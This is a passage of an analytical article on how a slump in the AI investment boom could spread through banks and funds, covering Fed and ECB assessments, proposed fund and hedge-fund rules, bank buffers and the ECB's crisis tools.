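The Fed pays more attention than the ECB to banks' own exposure to AI. It estimates that the largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That total covers large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose companies, private credit vehicles and utilities, so it is much broader than the ECB's €62 billion figure, which excludes lending through special-purpose companies. The gap is so wide that it is hard to be confident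 the definitions alone explain it, which suggests that direct losses are more likely at American banks than at European ones. If those American banks then lent less, European funds that borrow from them could also be affected.

The Fed also notes that US banks still have large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets, although their capital is near record highs. These losses would grow if long-term yields rose. In March 2023, such losses led to a crisis at Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers included many technology start-ups that were spending their deposits as new investment became scarce. To meet their withdrawals, the bank sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion, and frightened customers then tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. An AI slump could put the same pressure on a bank with many AI start-ups among its depositors, though the harm would be smaller if yields fell at the same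 time.

The Fed is less worried about other risks. 樊 reports that it judged business and household debt to be moderate overall, along with funding risks. It also surveyed people in the financial industry and elsewhere about the main threats. They mentioned AI more often than any other risk, but thought that cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could have the worst consequences. That ranking fits the history above, in which a large fall in share prices alone did limited harm to the financial system.

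The IMF's autumn assessment places more weight on debt, judging by the Swedish business site Realtid, whose headline warned that a leveraged AI boom threatened the world's markets. The ECB cited "Beneath the Resilience: Rising Risks, Unresolved Vulnerabilities", a chapter in the IMF's October *Global Financial Stability Report*, when arguing that banks and other financial firms need enough capital and cash of their own, because governments with high debts can do less to cushion the next shock. After 2007, governments could borrow cheaply to rescue banks. France, which pays around 5 per cent on its ten-year bonds, would find that much more expensive today.

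## What the ECB proposes to limit the spread

The ECB's proposals concern the funds and banks that could pass losses on. It does not propose to cap AI share prices or limit what AI firms borrow. The ECB can adopt few of the proposals itself. Most need a law, which the European Commission must propose and the European Parliament and national governments must approve, and national authorities supervise most funds.

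| Proposal | What it should reduce | Who can adopt it | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal terms that fit a fund's assets | Forced sales after redemptions | EU lawmakers | Partly in law |
| Larger, more usable buffers at money market funds | Shortages of cash among their investors | EU lawmakers | A proposal to go beyond rules from 2017 |
| Leverage limits or minimum haircuts for hedge funds | Forced sales of government bonds | National authorities for limits, EU lawmakers for general haircuts | Authorities can already set limits, but the EU has no general minimum haircut |
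| Keeping bank capital buffers | Cuts in lending after losses | National authorities, though the ECB can demand more | In force |

### Slower withdrawals and more usable cash

Morningstar reports that Vujčić said in his speech of 16 November that investment funds should better match their withdrawal terms to how easily they can sell their assets. For example, if savers ask for €100 million from a corporate bond fund that can sell €5 million of bonds a day without lowering their price, the fund needs 20 trading days, or about four weeks. A month's notice would let it avoid selling at a discount.

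In 2023 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries from large economies, similarly recommended that funds with at least 30 per cent of their assets in illiquid investments should offer withdrawals less often than daily or require long notice. The recommendation is not binding. An EU law that took effect in April 2026 requires managers of most open-ended funds to choose at least two tools from a list that includes notice periods, redemption fees and swing pricing. A manager can choose the last two and keep offering daily withdrawals, so the law does not guarantee the match that Vujčić wants.

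Money market funds hold very short-term debt, and companies and other funds use them much like bank accounts. A pension fund facing a margin call may meet it by withdrawing cash from a money market fund. If that fund cannot pay, the pension fund has to sell bonds instead. Vujčić wants money market funds to hold larger buffers that are "more usable in times of stress".

A large buffer can still be hard to use. For example, a money market fund might have assets of 100, including 30 that it can turn into cash within a week, and face withdrawals of 12. If the manager treats 30 per cent as a floor, 26.4 of the remaining 88 must be liquid. The manager can then use only 3.6 of the buffer and has to sell 8.4 of other assets. With a buffer of 40 and permission to run it down, the fund could pay all 12 from the buffer.

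EU rules encourage some managers to treat the 30 per cent as a floor. If a fund of a common type falls below it and loses more than 10 per cent of its assets to withdrawals in a day, its board must consider fees or limits on withdrawals. Investors who see the fund approaching 30 per cent therefore have a reason to withdraw their money.

### Limits on hedge fund borrowing

For hedge funds, Vujčić suggested considering leverage limits and minimum margins or haircuts, according to Morningstar.

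A minimum haircut forces a fund to put in more of its own money before markets come under stress. It also reduces the share of its bonds the fund must sell if lenders later raise the haircut. A fund with no spare capital has to sell half its bonds if the haircut rises from 1 to 2 per cent, but only a fifth if it rises from 4 to 5 per cent.

National authorities in the EU can already limit the leverage of alternative investment funds, a legal category that includes hedge funds. In 2024 Ireland and Luxembourg used this power to make sterling funds of the kind that British pension schemes used in 2022 hold enough capital to survive a three-percentage-point rise in yields. But many large hedge funds have managers in London or New York, so an Irish or French authority cannot simply impose a limit on them.

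A minimum haircut could apply to such a fund when it borrows from a European bank. The Financial Stability Board agreed minimum haircuts for some loans to non-banks about a decade ago, but excluded loans backed by government bonds, the relevant kind here. The EU would therefore have to go beyond the international standard. Unless Britain adopted a similar rule, a hedge fund could avoid the EU's by borrowing from a bank in London.

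### Why the ECB wants to keep bank buffers

Banks build up some of their capital in good times so that authorities can lower the requirement in bad times. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and must hold capital equal to 12 per cent of them. It holds exactly €12 billion, then loses €0.8 billion. To get back to 12 per cent without raising capital, it would have to cut those assets by about €6.7 billion. If the authority lowers the requirement to 11 per cent, the remaining €11.2 billion is enough and the bank can keep lending.

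The Review recommended keeping these buffers because the requirements were not holding back lending and widespread losses had not appeared, according to EconoTimes. All countries in the banking union, where the ECB supervises the largest banks, now have a buffer they can release. Several are raising theirs. Lithuania's countercyclical buffer, which authorities vary with the credit cycle, will rise from 1 to 1.25 per cent in August 2027, and Croatia's from 2 to 2.25 per cent in October 2027. Cyprus will introduce a 1 per cent buffer against systemic risk on 31 December 2026.

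Vujčić gave another speech, *Effective macroprudential policy in an uncertain world* (2026), on 2 December. Macroprudential policy aims to protect the financial system as a whole. According to Radiocor's *Bce*, an Italian news report, Vujčić wanted EU law to establish the principle that countries build up releasable buffers early. Newsquawk's *ECB Paper* reports that the ECB's Governing Council, its main decision-making body, also supports simpler rules for banks. These aims could conflict if lawmakers used simplification to lower the buffers.

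Releasing capital would help a bank absorb losses, but it would not supply the cash to repay fund clients who needed their deposits back. For that, the bank would need liquid assets or a loan from the central bank. Business with non-banks accounts for 22 per cent of the largest euro area banks' liabilities, according to an October 2025 ECB speech. Much of this is uninsured deposits, which customers may withdraw quickly. A fifth of the banks have around 90 per cent of the links with non-banks.

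### Why Vujčić wants more market finance anyway

In his speech of 16 November, Vujčić called for more market finance, which is in tension with his remark that the tools against systemic risk outside banks are still limited, Colliander reports. A year earlier, de Guindos had asked for a stronger framework for non-banks, according to Insurance Journal.

Mazzaferro's *Private assets and non-bank lending* (2026) reports that investment funds and other non-bank lenders provided 18 per cent of credit to euro area companies in 2014 and nearly 23 per cent in 2024. The ECB speech of October 2025 linked this shift to credit moving where regulation is less strict. In May 2026 the campaign group Finance Watch warned that European regulators still did not monitor the ties between banks and non-banks closely enough, according to Agence Europe's *Finance Watch warns of growing risks posed by non-bank finance*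 (2026).

Vujčić's two aims are compatible if the new money comes as long-term equity. A young company with no profits and little collateral is a poor candidate for a bank loan. A fund that keeps its investors' money for ten years can buy shares in the company without having to sell them in a slump. Its investors may lose a lot, but they cannot force the fund to sell by rushing to withdraw their money.

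The ECB wants faster progress on the savings and investments union, the EU's plan to direct more household savings into companies. EconoTimes reports that the plan includes deeper share markets and more integrated supervision. But if savers moved their money into funds that allow daily withdrawals before the safeguards were ready, the plan would increase the forced sales that Vujčić fears.

### The case against tighter rules

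Stronger buffers cost investors some income. If a money market fund moved another 10 per cent of its assets into investments that paid 0.3 percentage points less, its yearly return would fall by 0.03 percentage points. A company with €10 million in the fund would earn €3,000 less a year. That seems a modest price for keeping cash available in a crisis, but the company would pay it every year and might never need the protection.

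Slower withdrawals have a different drawback. A saver who needs a house deposit next week cannot use a fund that requires a month's notice, and might move to an ETF instead. The best reply is that most funds would not need to change. A fund that owns large companies' shares could still offer daily withdrawals, and a fund whose assets take weeks to sell could never have paid everyone quickly anyway.

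Rules can also cause the sales they are meant to prevent. In March 2020, investors withdrew from American money market funds faster when the funds' liquid assets were close to a regulatory threshold of 30 per cent. In 2023, American regulators removed the link between that threshold and limits on withdrawals, and raised the required share of liquid assets to 50 per cent. The episode supports Vujčić's emphasis on buffers that funds can use, but it is also an argument against any new rule with a fixed trigger. Notice periods have a similar weakness, because worried savers may give notice early.

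Limits on hedge fund leverage could hurt governments. If a new rule lowered maximum leverage from 25 to 20, funds at the limit would have to sell a fifth of their bonds or find more capital. Introducing it during the French sell-off in October would have been reckless. Lawmakers could avoid most of the problem by phasing the rule in or applying it only to new loans.

The limit would still have a permanent cost. In the earlier example of the basis trade, a fund earned 0.1 on 4 of its own capital. If it had to put in 8, it would need to earn 0.2 for the same return. If a 0.1 per cent lower bond price provided all of the extra profit, the yield on a bond with a duration of eight years would rise by just over one basis point. A government that sold €400 billion of such bonds would pay about €50 million more a year. That is a small cost if the limit prevents a panic, but it could be higher if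 hedge funds left the market altogether.

### What the ECB could do in a crisis

When banks run short of cash, the ECB can act within hours by lending them euros against collateral, and dollars through a standing arrangement with the Fed. It can also buy bonds in the market, as it did in 2020, though EU law bars it from buying them directly from governments.

The ECB does not normally lend to investment funds, pension funds or insurers, so it has to rely on banks to pass cash on to them, and banks may hesitate in a panic. The Bank of England went further after 2022 and created a facility that lends to eligible pension funds and insurers against British government bonds. The ECB could also do little for a data-centre owner that had lost its tenant, because a loan would not replace the rent.

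If a single government's borrowing costs jumped, the ECB could use its Transmission Protection Instrument, announced in July 2022. The programme lets it buy that country's bonds in the market, mainly those with one to ten years left to maturity, with no limit set in advance. Its purpose is to stop a disorderly rise in yields that the country's economic situation does not justify, because such a rise can prevent the ECB's interest rate decisions from having similar effects across the euro area.

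The Governing Council decides whether to buy, and considers whether the country:

- follows the EU's budget rules, which means that it has not failed to act on a formal instruction to cut its deficit
- has no severe economic imbalances that it has failed to correct
- has sustainable public debt
- pursues sound policies and keeps its commitments to the EU.

France has been under the EU's excessive deficit procedure since 2024. That alone does not exclude it, but an official finding that France had not taken effective action would count heavily against it.

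The ECB's November assessment gave no reason to use the programme. The Review described government bond markets as orderly, according to EconoTimes, and the ECB thought French spreads reflected investors' view of the risk. If that assessment was right, buying French bonds would have protected France from the consequences of its own budget.

Forced sales by hedge funds after an AI slump would be closer to what the programme is for. But if French politics worsened at the same time, the ECB would have to judge how much of the rise in yields came from the sales. The programme also focuses on maturities of up to ten years, so it would give less direct support to the longest bonds, where hyperscalers compete most with governments for investors.

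### Why inflation leaves less room for a rescue

After the dotcom crash the Fed cut its main interest rate from 6.5 to 1 per cent, and the ECB cut its rate from 4.75 to 2 per cent. Both could do so because inflation was not a serious obstacle. In November 2025 euro area inflation was still close to the ECB's 2 per cent target, as de Guindos said at the time. A year later energy prices had pushed it up and central banks were raising rates. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports that some American policymakers raised the possibility of a half-point increase in December.

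An energy shock can raise inflation and weaken growth at the same time, a risk that de Guindos described in May, according to Politis' *ECB Warns of Rising Risks to Eurozone Financial Stability*. Such a shock is especially hard to respond to because cutting rates or buying bonds on a large scale would support borrowers but could keep inflation high.

The obstacle might not last, because a deep AI slump could also reduce inflation. Euro area inflation fell from about 4 per cent in July 2008 to below zero a year later, after the financial crisis and a collapse in oil prices. Central banks can also cut rates by more now than they could in 2020, when the ECB's deposit rate was already negative. The greatest difficulty would come in the first weeks, when markets were falling but inflation had not yet slowed.

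The Transmission Protection Instrument is less affected. The ECB announced the instrument on the day it raised interest rates by half a percentage point, and designed it so that bond purchases would not loosen monetary policy overall. When the ECB buys one country's bonds, it can offset the cash this creates, for example by holding fewer other bonds.

Interest on new debt is a more lasting problem for governments. If France borrowed €100 billion at 5 per cent to support its economy, it would pay €5 billion a year in interest. In 2020, when its ten-year yield was around zero, it would have paid almost nothing.

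### Borrowers and lenders outside the ECB's reach

Even if the EU adopted every proposal, it would not control most of the AI debt. The hyperscalers are American, and so are many of the investors and private credit funds that lend to them. The companies and American authorities, not the ECB, decide when Meta puts a lease on its balance sheet, how much Oracle borrows and how often an American fund lets investors withdraw.

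The ECB has more influence over how the losses spread within Europe. It can question euro area banks about their loans to AI firms and hedge funds, including the European subsidiaries of large American banks that it supervises. It can also decide which bonds it accepts as collateral. National authorities can monitor which local funds buy the hyperscalers' euro bonds. These powers could limit the damage in Europe, but they would not make a fall in American AI valuations less likely.

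Vujčić called in December for more information sharing and coordination across borders, and for countries to carry out internationally agreed reforms without delay, according to Radiocor. Europe would need that cooperation most if its banks ran short of dollars, since the ECB can create only euros and would have to get dollars from the Fed.
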